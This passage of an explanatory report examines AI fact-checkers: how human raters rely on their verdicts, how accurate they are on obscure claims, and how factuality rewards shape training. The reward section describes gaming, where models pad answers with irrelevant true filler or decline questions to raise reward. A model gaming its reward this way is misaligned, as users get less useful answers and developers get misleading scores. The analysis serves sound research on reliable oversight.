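| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the checker's 60.5% accuracy. One caption in the paper lists 69.3% for the unaided group, but 67.3% fits the breakdown better.

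Only the search results with selected quotes, which Jain and colleagues call evidence, significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the checker was right and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the checker was right, but raters then relied on the checker too much, which canceled most of the benefit.

A likely reason is that a checker can find useful evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose it quotes a source that dates the first issue of the naturalists' journal to 1910, but still accepts 1908 as the date of Garrow's moss list. A rater who sees only the quote has to work out what it means and may notice the conflict, while one who also sees the checker's verdict of "accurate" may not think about the dates at all.

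The team offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unaided raters offered the bonus did better on sentences that the checker had got wrong, but the bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any group or reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the checker's verdicts.

The team then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, and the majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these verdicts with the checker's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences gave 91.3% accuracy overall, the best result in the study. About 167 of the 1,918 verdicts were still wrong. By the paper's figures, about 125 of those were confident mistakes by the checker on sentences that no rater saw, so better help for raters couldn't have prevented them.

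### What changed with practice

The evidence may not account for all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The two human figures came from different waves, and people from earlier waves could take part in the later one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

A third wave supports this. By then, the pool of raters had more experience of fact-checking, including work for other teams. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when the 280 hardest sentences were routed to unaided raters and 90.5%, practically the same, when they were routed to raters who saw the evidence. Raters who saw the checker's full output, including its confidence, did worse on the 280 sentences than unaided raters (70.0% against 74.1%).

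The six-point difference within the second wave is the fairest estimate of how much the evidence helped inexperienced raters. The effect may be close to zero for experienced raters. A developer who employs the same raters for months might gain more by training them than by building an assistant, at least for sentences of this kind. The study doesn't report results for obscure claims separately, so we can't tell from the second or third wave whether evidence would still help experienced raters check them.

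### When should a rater see the verdict?

The results of Si and colleagues and of Jain and colleagues are closer than they first appear. Let $a$ be the share of claims on which the AI is right. If raters' accuracy in each column of the Google DeepMind table stayed the same as $a$ changed, their overall accuracy would be

$$0.86a + 0.45(1-a)$$

with the reasoning and verdicts, and

$$0.793a + 0.64(1-a)$$

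with the evidence alone. Showing the verdicts is better only if $a$ is above about 74%. But once $a$ passes about 76%, the AI's verdict by itself is more accurate than a rater with either kind of help.

The same calculation with Si and colleagues' data gives 70% and 73%, so showing one crowdworker the AI's verdict is the best policy only in that narrow range of AI accuracy. Below it, showing the evidence alone is better, and above it, the rater makes the label worse. Raters' accuracy probably wouldn't stay fixed as the calculation assumes, and a majority vote would change the numbers, but the calculation helps explain why evidence did best on sentences where the checker was right only 60.5% of the time.

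### How many more sentences can people check?

Every form of assistance in the second wave made raters slower. Search results alone added the most time, perhaps because raters had so much to read.

Unaided raters in the first wave completed 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. In the later wave with evidence, raters completed 14.8 an hour, or one every 4.1 minutes. With routing, though, they had to check only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, so $f = 280/1918 \approx 0.146$. Using the earlier formula for the gain in responses per human hour, and the same number of raters per sentence, gives

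$$\frac{t}{f\,t'} = \frac{60/25.2}{0.146 \times 60/14.8} \approx 4.0$$

The same human hours therefore cover about four times as many prompts. The gain disappears when $f$ reaches $14.8/25.2$, or about 0.59, because the slower pace then adds as much time as checking fewer sentences saves.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 human hours, with five ratings for each sentence that people check.

| Arrangement | Share of sentences sent to people | Ratings per hour | Sentences with a verdict |
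|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 100% | 25.2 | 5,040 |
| Evidence, no routing | 100% | 14.8 | 2,960 |
| Routing, no evidence | 14.6% | 25.2 | 34,500 |
| Routing and evidence | 14.6% | 14.8 | 20,300 |
| Routing and evidence, higher threshold | 31.9% | 14.8 | 9,300 |

All of the gain comes from routing. Evidence makes inexperienced raters' verdicts more accurate, but the extra time it takes reduces the gain from nearly sevenfold to fourfold. If experienced raters no longer benefit from the evidence, that time is wasted on them.

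The fourfold figure is a rough estimate because the two speeds come from separate waves. Raters in the wave with evidence worked on a wider set of 611 sentences, on which the checker's confidence was 0.75 or lower, and the 280 hardest sentences may take longer. If a developer sends all 611 to people, the process still covers nearly twice as many sentences as raters could check alone, as the last row of the table shows.

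The third wave suggests that the comparison may also overstate how much assistance slows raters. Its four groups, one of them unaided, averaged 13.0 ratings an hour. If the unaided group had matched the first wave's pace of 25.2, the other three would have averaged about nine, well below the 14.8 of the earlier wave. It seems more likely that the unaided raters slowed down too. If assistance did not affect speed, the gain from routing would be closer to sevenfold.

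Giving verdicts on more sentences doesn't necessarily cover more prompts, because a response usually contains several sentences. Routing with evidence is 91.3% accurate per sentence. If mistakes are independent, it would get every verdict right on a twelve-sentence response only about 34% of the time, compared with 21% for the checker alone and 8% for the first wave's majority verdict. None of the three is accurate enough for a developer who needs a reliable verdict on the whole response.

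Checking the Garrow biography would also use up the time savings. If the checker had low confidence in exactly the biography's eight obscure claims, and each claim were a separate sentence, $f$ would be 0.67. That is above the break-even point, so raters with evidence would get through fewer such biographies than raters working alone at the first wave's pace.

### Specialist questions

Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to an AI model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations went with worse answers. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only if people know things that the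 model doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues chose law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, as subjects because most people know little about them. In their first experiment, 192 crowdworkers each answered four two-choice questions. They were right 55% of the time before they talked to a model and 71% afterwards. The conversation helped, but people were still less accurate than the model's initial answers, which were right 75% of the time.

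Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading both sides did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong. Si and colleagues had found the same improvement with two-sided explanations.

The second experiment gave 106 freelancers web access and more time. Each worked through 48 questions and was paid $17.50 per question. For each question, they first saw an answer and an argument by GPT-4, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4.

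The list didn't improve accuracy. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting them as by researching for 20 minutes. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A participant who confirmed one minor point in GPT-4's argument may have taken it as support for the whole answer.

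Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI output. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two got 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer first may help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, but ten people are too few for firm conclusions.

Part of the problem was the quality of the help, since specialists judged only about 40% of the points on GPT-4's lists likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction. A newer model might suggest better searches, but it would also be right more often, which would give people even more reason to accept its mistakes.

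### Experts who audit an AI checker

The largest improvement was among the experts in Huang and colleagues' study, PhD students who checked the claims themselves before seeing any AI output. Working alone, they got only 60.8% of the hidden test claims right. In three further rounds, they reviewed the verdicts and reasons of increasingly strong AI checkers and changed their own verdicts if the AI had better evidence. They did not know how good each checker was, and the instructions said that both they and the AI had made mistakes.

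| Round | AI checker | Claims that needed expert work | Share of total expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues also break down how experts responded to the AI, with totals that match the first audit round. The AI was right and the expert wrong on 40 of the 143 hidden claims, and the experts accepted 32 of those corrections. The expert was right and the AI wrong on another 23, and the experts kept their verdict on 19. They ended the round with 80.4% accuracy, compared with about 73% for the AI. The crowdworkers in Si and colleagues' study, by contrast, did worse than the AI they were reading.

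The experts also worked faster as auditors. They spent about 55% as long per claim in the first audit round as in the original check, and about 30% as long in the last two rounds. These figures come from dividing the share of expert time by the number of claims.

Some of these gains may have other causes. The experts already knew the reports and sources from their first check, which would have saved time even without AI. A second look might also have raised their accuracy, and no group checked the claims twice without help. Most of the hidden claims were false, so experts would also have scored better just by becoming more suspicious. But rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, so suspicion alone can't easily explain a final score above that.

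### Why judging an objection can be easier than finding one

A rater who is given a specific objection to a claim can concentrate on that objection and the evidence for it, instead of considering everything that might be wrong with the claim. Saunders and colleagues compare this to the principle in computer science that checking a proposed solution is generally easier than finding one.

With Garrow's moss list, the rater only has to confirm that the journal is the right one and when it began, instead of finding a copy and searching several years of issues.

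A true claim can't be confirmed as quickly. An AI checker can save the rater a search by finding Garrow's birth record, but if it finds nothing and raises no objection, the rater still doesn't know whether 1871 is correct. Audits also don't reliably catch errors the AI misses. In the first audit round, the expert and the AI were both wrong about 16 hidden claims, and the experts corrected none of them.

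Bad objections also take time to reject. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that caught more real bugs also tended to invent more false ones. If a critic raises ten objections to the Garrow biography and only two are sound, the rater has to investigate all ten, and some of the bad ones may involve technical points about hawkweeds. The experts in Huang and colleagues' study could probably reject many bad objections quickly because, unlike a crowdworker, they knew the field and had already looked at the claim.

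Developers may not need to audit every disagreement. When Huang and colleagues replayed their data with a random 75% of disagreements audited in each round, accuracy reached 89.5%, compared with 90.9% when all were audited. Accuracy fell to 76.2% when only 25% were audited.

Skipping the original check, which took almost two-thirds of the experts' time, would save the most time, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this. Experts who saw the AI's verdict from the start might be nearly as accurate and much faster, or they might accept more of its mistakes, as the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

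## How accurate are automated checkers on obscure claims?

In recent tests, the better automated checkers gave the right verdict on roughly 75% to 88% of claims. Most of these tests don't separate well-known subjects from little-known ones, and many leave out the most obscure subjects. The reference labels are also least reliable for obscure claims, so the checkers' accuracy on them is hard to measure.

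### Who is wrong when a checker and a rater disagree?

Researchers often score a checker by how often it agrees with people. If every verdict is either "true" or "false", exactly one side is wrong in each disagreement. Let $d$ be the share of claims on which they disagree and $b$ the share on which both are wrong. Their error rates then satisfy

$$e_{\text{checker}} + e_{\text{rater}} = d + 2b$$

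The agreement rate gives $d$, but it doesn't show how the errors divide between the two sides or how large $b$ is.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an automated checker, or grader, that uses web search to find major and minor errors in a response. OpenAI ran it on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People independently judged the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. This figure alone doesn't establish the grader's accuracy, because either the grader or the human raters could have been wrong in every disagreement.

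OpenAI inspected the disagreements between the grader and the people, and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors. This is encouraging, though OpenAI doesn't report how many disagreements it inspected or how often each side was right. People also judged only the claims the grader had extracted, so the comparison couldn't reveal errors in statements it had skipped.

Wei and colleagues reported a similar result for SAFE in 2024. SAFE agreed with the human labels from Min and colleagues' biographies on 72% of claims, and in a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers sided with SAFE 76 times. If that sample is representative, SAFE was wrong, and the raters possibly right, on about 7% of all claims ($0.28 \times 0.24$). But the raters checked against Wikipedia alone, while SAFE searched the web, so some of the raters' "errors" were only gaps in Wikipedia. Song and colleagues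 also point out that this test covered only biographies.

Reviewing only the claims where a checker disagrees with the label can raise the checker's measured accuracy but never lower it. Huang and colleagues reviewed DeepFact-Eval's disagreements on two older test sets. On SciFact, its estimated accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points, to 94.7%, and on Factcheck-Bench it rose by 11 points, to 93.0%, because many of the disagreements came from faulty or ambiguous labels. Even if all the corrections were right, a claim that both the label and the checker got wrong would still have counted as correct. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements as well would give an estimate of how often both are wrong.

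For obscure claims, $b$ could be large. A rater and a checker may both find the wrong Winifred Garrow, and their agreement will then look like evidence that the checker works.

### Good averages from unreliable verdicts

A checker can also estimate a model's overall score well while often being wrong about individual claims, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

A checker can estimate the overall share of supported claims more accurately than another and still be worse at identifying the unsupported ones. Min and colleagues found this when they tested several versions of the automated checker FActScore. According to their human raters, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. One version, built on a small open model, estimated 58.7%. Another used ChatGPT as the judge and estimated 65.1%, mostly because it accepted claims it should have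 rejected. But the ChatGPT version was better at identifying unsupported claims. It scored 80.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of unsupported claims a checker finds with the share of its rejections that are correct, while the version built on the small model scored 70.5.

The first version might be better for comparing two models, but the second is probably better for training, because each wrong verdict there rewards or penalises a particular claim.

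### Reading evidence and finding it

Niwa and colleagues used their Japanese benchmark to test how much a checker's accuracy depends on the evidence it receives. They compared GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and four smaller open models on 1,738 claims. Each model labeled claims "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

The table gives their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the three labels equally. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

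| Evidence the model received | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Four open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444–0.490 |
| The passage that raters had quoted | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691–0.752 |
| A long extract from the page containing it | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569–0.670 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458–0.624 |

The small models did almost as well as the large ones when given the right passage. Differences appeared when the models had to choose among pages. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost almost no accuracy at that step, and most of their loss came from having to find the relevant passage in a longer text.

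This test still made searching easier than it is in practice. Niwa and colleagues had already collected the pages, and the extract from any page that raters had cited always included the passage they quoted. A checker looking for Garrow's moss list would first have to identify the naturalists' journal as a source to search for.

Accuracy was also lower on the claims that mattered most, those that directly answered the user's question, such as whether calling an ambulance costs money. These were about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest gave supplementary details. With the long extract as evidence, Sonnet 5 correctly judged 67.0% of the direct answers and 77.0% of the supplementary claims. GPT-5.1 scored 70.7% and 74.7%. All six models were less accurate on direct answers, although the difference was statistically significant for only three, including Sonnet 5. Both kinds of claim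 had nearly the same mix of labels, so that doesn't explain the gap. One possible explanation is that the questions came from misleading rumours, and online sources are most likely to confuse a reader about the direct answers.

Another weakness of the small models, which would matter in training, is that they accepted nearly every claim when Niwa and colleagues also showed them the whole response. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims "supported" when given the claim and the quoted passage, and 93% when also given the question and response, even though it was instructed to judge only the claim. The labels from GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less.

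Human raters gave 29.2% of the benchmark's 1,913 claims the verdict "not enough information", usually because the candidate pages from the search didn't settle the claim. Only two claims had no candidate pages, and the average was 9.4 per claim.

A checker gets credit for answering "not enough information" on these claims. They make up about 32% of the test, so even a checker with a perfect score would leave that share without a verdict of true or false. A developer could use such a checker to avoid mislabelling claims about Garrow, but those claims would remain unchecked.

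### Claims from research reports

The older checkers do much worse on specialised research. Huang and colleagues compared seven checkers on 621 sentences from research reports. They used their expert-audited labels and counted "contradictory" and "inconclusive" as "unsupported". The table shows five of the results. The last column is an estimate based on their reported accuracy, precision and recall.

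| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | About 23% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | About 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | About 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | About 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | About 20% |

The first four checkers all used GPT-4.1, so the differences among them come from how they search and read. SAFE and DeepFact-Eval accepted a similar share of the unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval's advantage came almost entirely from the supported claims, most of which SAFE rejected. Huang and colleagues explain that checkers reading only search snippets often default to "unsupported" when they can't find evidence. About 60% of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have scored higher than SAFE.

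GPT-Researcher, an agent built to write research reports, made the opposite mistake. It found plenty of text on the right subject and treated it as support for the claim. When checking claims about Garrow, a checker like this might accept the 1908 date because it found a page about Northumberland's mosses, while SAFE might reject her true year of birth because no snippet mentioned it.

DeepFact-Eval's lead of 27.5 percentage points over SAFE probably overstates its advantage somewhat. In two of the three audit rounds that produced the final labels, experts reviewed verdicts and arguments from DeepFact-Eval. Its arguments could therefore lead them to change the labels it was later scored against, whereas SAFE's could not. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated audits can shift a benchmark towards a checker's style of reasoning and searching. But no competing checker beat DeepFact-Eval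 on the hidden claims with known answers, so the audits seem unlikely to account for the whole lead.

### What happens as subjects become less known?

Many studies show scores falling as subjects become more obscure. These scores are usually meant to measure the model that wrote the answers, but if the checker also becomes less accurate on obscure subjects, some of the apparent decline may come from checker errors.

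ChatGPT's fall from 80% to 16% across Min and colleagues' five levels of fame measures how accurately a model answers, as judged by people, rather than how accurately an automated checker judges claims. The score of Perplexity's system, which searches the web, still fell by half over the same range. To test how much of the decline came from using Wikipedia as the only evidence, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for support for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people. Three were true, including one about a memoir that they found on Google Books but not on Wikipedia. All these people had Wikipedia pages, so the share of unsupported claims that are true could be much higher for someone like Garrow.

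*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to separate the two kinds of error. The researchers asked GPT-5 and two small open models about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and cars, grouped by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. An automated checker based on FActScore then judged the same set of answers using different evidence each time. In one case it could use only the subject's own Wikipedia page, and in another it could also use pages from a Wikipedia search.

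| GPT-5's answers about | Own page: best known | Own page: least known | With search: best known | With search: least known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 66% | 53% |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 63% | 76% | 62% |
| Cars | 77% | 63% | 67% | 59% |

Adding the search results cut the gap between well-known and little-known subjects by almost half, although GPT-5's answers hadn't changed. For the best-known subjects, the extra pages lowered the score by 8 to 12 percentage points. More evidence doesn't make a claim less true, so the checker must have made mistakes either with the extra pages or without them. Braslavski and colleagues suggest that the main page was already sufficient for these subjects. The checker read only the five paragraphs ranked most relevant, so a paragraph from another page could replace a more useful one.

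The checker was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger one might handle the extra pages better. To measure errors without using a model as judge, the team also extracted the river lengths from the answers and compared them with Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5's average error was 10% for the best-known rivers, 4% for the middle group and 17% for the least known. The Llama model's error rose from 7% for the best-known rivers to 63% for the least known. The answering models therefore made larger errors on the least-known rivers than on the best-known ones, though the pattern was much clearer for the small model. Wikidata can also be wrong. It gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave 156.

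*Beyond Questions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on 600 subjects and found that the effect of a subject's popularity depended on the model. Between 51% and 54% of Llama 4 Scout's statements were correct in each of three popularity groups, but it gave only a small fraction of the facts it could have.

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence on automated checkers' mistakes. The researchers collected 7,917 names of people, products, places and other things from real chatbot conversations, and 52% had no Wikipedia page. Their checker followed FActScore's method but used up to ten web pages per name. For 50 of the names, they reviewed every claim the checker had marked as unsupported in answers by three models. Between 19% and 27% of these claims weren't errors by the answering model. Sometimes the checker hadn't retrieved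 the relevant passage, and sometimes it had retrieved it but misjudged it.

For well-known subjects, false alarms at this rate make little difference to a score. The checker marked only about 8% of GPT-4o's claims as unsupported, and if 19% of those were false alarms, the score would be about 1.5 points too low. On a subject where the checker marks half of all claims as unsupported, the same rate would lower the score by nearly 10 points. The rate may also be higher for obscure subjects, but Zhao, Goyal and colleagues don't break it down by rarity. They also didn't review the claims that the checker accepted, so the study can't show how many of those were false.

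Two other results suggest that checkers have more trouble with obscure subjects. *CommonWhy* (2026) compared models on common-sense questions about popular and little-known subjects. Both sets required the same reasoning, but every model did worse on the little-known subjects. A checker that relies partly on memory could have the same weakness. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that search systems can have it too. Many of these systems turn each text into a list of numbers and return the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. According to earlier research it cites, such systems do far worse than an older word-matching method on simple questions about named subjects, and work mainly for names that were common in their training data.

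### The subjects that test sets leave out

Someone as obscure as Garrow would not appear in most of these tests. Min et al. and Braslavski et al. included only subjects with a Wikipedia page. Braslavski et al. also removed very short pages, because a page of one or two sentences can't confirm much, which cut the eligible rivers from 40,914 to 17,783. Wikidata lists more than 426,000 rivers, so even the "least known" group comes from the best-documented 4%.

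Zhao, Goyal and colleagues didn't require names to have Wikipedia pages, but they dropped any name left without a usable web page. They also removed names with more than one meaning. This was sensible for a reliable benchmark, but shared names are common among obscure subjects. Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 rivers whose names were not unique, and English Wikipedia alone has eight Colorado Rivers.

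Accuracy also varies by language. Braslavski and colleagues translated Min and colleagues' labelled claims and evidence into Chinese and ran their checker on them. It rated 53.9% of the claims as supported, compared with 61.7% in the human labels. In their main test, search results lowered GPT-5's Chinese score on rivers from 38% to 20%. The researchers suspect that the system ranked irrelevant passages too highly. An English-speaking developer could easily miss this kind of failure. The results showed no clear pattern across continents.

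### Why the same checker gives worse labels on obscure subjects

A checker's verdicts become less reliable on obscure subjects even if the checker itself is just as good there. The reason is that more of the claims it sees are false. If a share $p$ of claims are true, and the checker accepts a share $s$ of the true ones and a share $w$ of the false ones, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)w}$$

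DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 accepted about 88% of supported claims and 23% of unsupported ones. If those rates held on every subject, 97% of accepted claims would be true on subjects where 90% of the answering model's claims are true. On subjects where only half of its claims are true, that would fall to 79%, and about a fifth of the claims rewarded in training would be false.

For the same reason, a confidence score that works well on ordinary prompts may not work on obscure ones. Jain and colleagues found their checker's confidence fairly well calibrated, but they measured this on sentences sampled from a realistic mix of users' prompts. Suppose the checker is 90% confident in its verdict on each of 100 sentences, 95 about familiar subjects and five about obscure ones. If it gets 87 of the familiar sentences and three of the obscure ones right, it looks perfectly calibrated overall, but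 it is right on only 60% of the obscure sentences. A developer who accepts all verdicts with 90% confidence would never send those five to a rater.

Measuring calibration separately for little-known subjects would reveal the problem, but it would require reliable reference labels for obscure claims.

### When the checker makes the same mistake as the model

An automated checker is most likely to miss a false claim if it would make the same mistake itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible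 than others, but a checker would be prone to the same errors.

A more capable checker doesn't necessarily help, because more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model judged others by its own answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. In another of its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI used o3 to check answers from o3 itself and from newer OpenAI models. Unlike the judges in the multiple-choice study, however, o3 could browse the web while checking.

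Searching corrects many of a checker's errors. In Niwa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.549 with no evidence to 0.700 with extracts from up to ten pages. But a checker can still be wrong when it has the right evidence. One version of Min and colleagues' checker accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even though it could consult his Wikipedia page, which describes him as Canadian. Min and colleagues attribute this to an association between the name and the nationality. An answering model with the same association would be likely to make the same false claim.

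Searching also introduces a new kind of shared error. If the answering model takes a false statement from a web page and the checker finds the same page, the checker will confirm it, even if the two models come from different companies and share only a search engine. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues reviewed 119 claims by search-based models that their checker had marked as unsupported, and attributed about 18% of them to contradictory information on the web. In one case, two pages gave different job titles for the same Microsoft researcher. The checker could notice the conflict because both versions were online.

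There may be only one account of a little-known person online. Suppose a family-history website has merged Garrow with a namesake and wrongly gives her birth year as 1868. A model that searches the web may repeat the date, and a checker that searches for it will probably find the same website. A developer could tell the checker to ignore any page the answering model used, or to require two independent sources. Either rule would stop the error but would also prevent the checker from confirming a true claim that has only one source online.

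## Does training on automatically checked answers make models more factual on more prompts?

Developers who train a model on an automated checker's verdicts usually report large gains in their own tests. An independent comparison from October 2026 re-ran five such methods and found hardly any improvement over the untrained model. Where models did improve, they mostly learned to leave out doubtful claims or decline to answer. Few experiments vary the range of subjects used in training, so most can't show whether wider coverage helps.

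### From verdicts to preference pairs

Training can use an automatic checker's scores instead of human raters' comparisons. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the checker scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the higher-scoring ones.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2024, which worked roughly as follows. FLAME ranked responses to factual requests by the share of their claims that the evidence supported. FactAlign labelled a response good if its SAFE score beat the model's own average and bad otherwise. It also labelled individual sentences.

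In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a team at Meta had a model write ten responses to each prompt and scored them with VeriScore. From each set of ten, the team took the two responses whose precision differed most, provided that the gap was more than 10 percentage points and the lengths differed by no more than 10%. The more factual response tends to be shorter, so without the length limit the model would learn to write shorter responses. About 3,700 prompts produced a usable pair.

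The team trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift. Training raises this score for the better response relative to the worse one.

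DPO compares whole responses, so if the better of two Garrow biographies has the right year of birth but the wrong date for the moss list, training makes both statements more likely. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a checker to label every sentence, then ignored the false sentences in the better response and the true ones in the worse response during training. On 177 test questions, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO.

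But the same checker had supplied the training labels. When Gu and colleagues scored the test answers with FActScore instead, the gain was 6 points (from 19.4% to 25.6%) rather than 28. The two checkers count different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to be wary of any gain measured only with the checker used in training.

### Two rewards

Preference pairs are fixed before training starts, so they can't correct errors the model picks up later. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses and the checker scores them as they arrive. The Meta team found VeriScore too slow for this, at about two minutes per response. They ran its steps in parallel on 32 processors and cut the time to under five seconds.

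Their reward is continuous, meaning that it can take many values:

$$R(x, y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the response and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the response better than one from the original model. A response in the wrong format gets $-1$. The team's main version sets $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$.

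Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a binary reward instead. A language model compares the whole response with retrieved web pages, and

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it finds no contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training maximises the average of this reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

The table shows the scores that possible responses about Garrow get under both rewards. As before, a web search confirms six of the full biography's twelve claims. The continuous column leaves out the relevance bonus of up to 0.1.

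| Response | Claims | Supported | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two easy claims | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Full biography | 12 | 6 | 0.46 | 0 or 1 |
| Full biography and three facts about Hexham | 15 | 9 | 0.56 | 0 or 1 |
| Declines, then gives twelve facts about botany | 12 | 12 | 0.92 | 1 |

The 1 added to the denominator makes the continuous reward favour detail even with $\lambda = 0$. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, and 50 out of 50 score 0.98. Declining to answer scores 0, apart from a possible relevance bonus. A biography with one supported claim and eleven invented ones scores 0.08, so the reward does little to encourage declining, even when the model can produce almost no correct claims about Garrow.

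Filler, meaning true statements that don't answer the question, also raises this reward. The three facts about Hexham raise the biography's precision from 50% to 60% and its reward by 0.101. That is slightly more than the relevance bonus, so the model still gains reward by adding them even if the judge then prefers the original model's response.

The binary reward gives no credit for detail, and a response with one false statement earns nothing, even if the rest are true. If the model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, answering earns $p$ on average and declining earns 1. Only the drift penalty keeps the model from declining every question. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a weak penalty led to very short, uninformative responses.

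Another weakness of the binary reward for obscure subjects is that it penalises contradictions but not missing evidence. The biography scores 0 if the retrieved pages show when the naturalists' journal first appeared. Otherwise, it can earn the full reward despite the false moss date, the false hawkweed claim and any number of other inventions.

### What the developers reported

The Meta team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 7,000 prompts that another model wrote to resemble real chatbot requests and factual test questions. The team used the first 3,000 for supervised training on the most precise of ten responses to each prompt, and the rest for DPO or reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

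| Training | Precision | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised, then continuous reward | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and reinforcement learning reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's responses to those of the DPO model.

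Without the relevance bonus, precision was slightly higher (69.7%), but the win rate fell to 43.5%. Adding a small reward for detail, still without the bonus, produced the highest precision of any version the team tried (74.5%, with 38.3 supported claims) but the lowest win rate (36.9%). The team looked at the responses and found that the model had added general statements that had little to do with the question.

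Chen and colleagues compared rewards for training another small model, Qwen3-8B, using prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's models. The first two columns of results show the share of claims or short answers that were wrong, and the last column shows a general measure of response quality.

| Training | Wrong claims in long responses | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
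| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward from a general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
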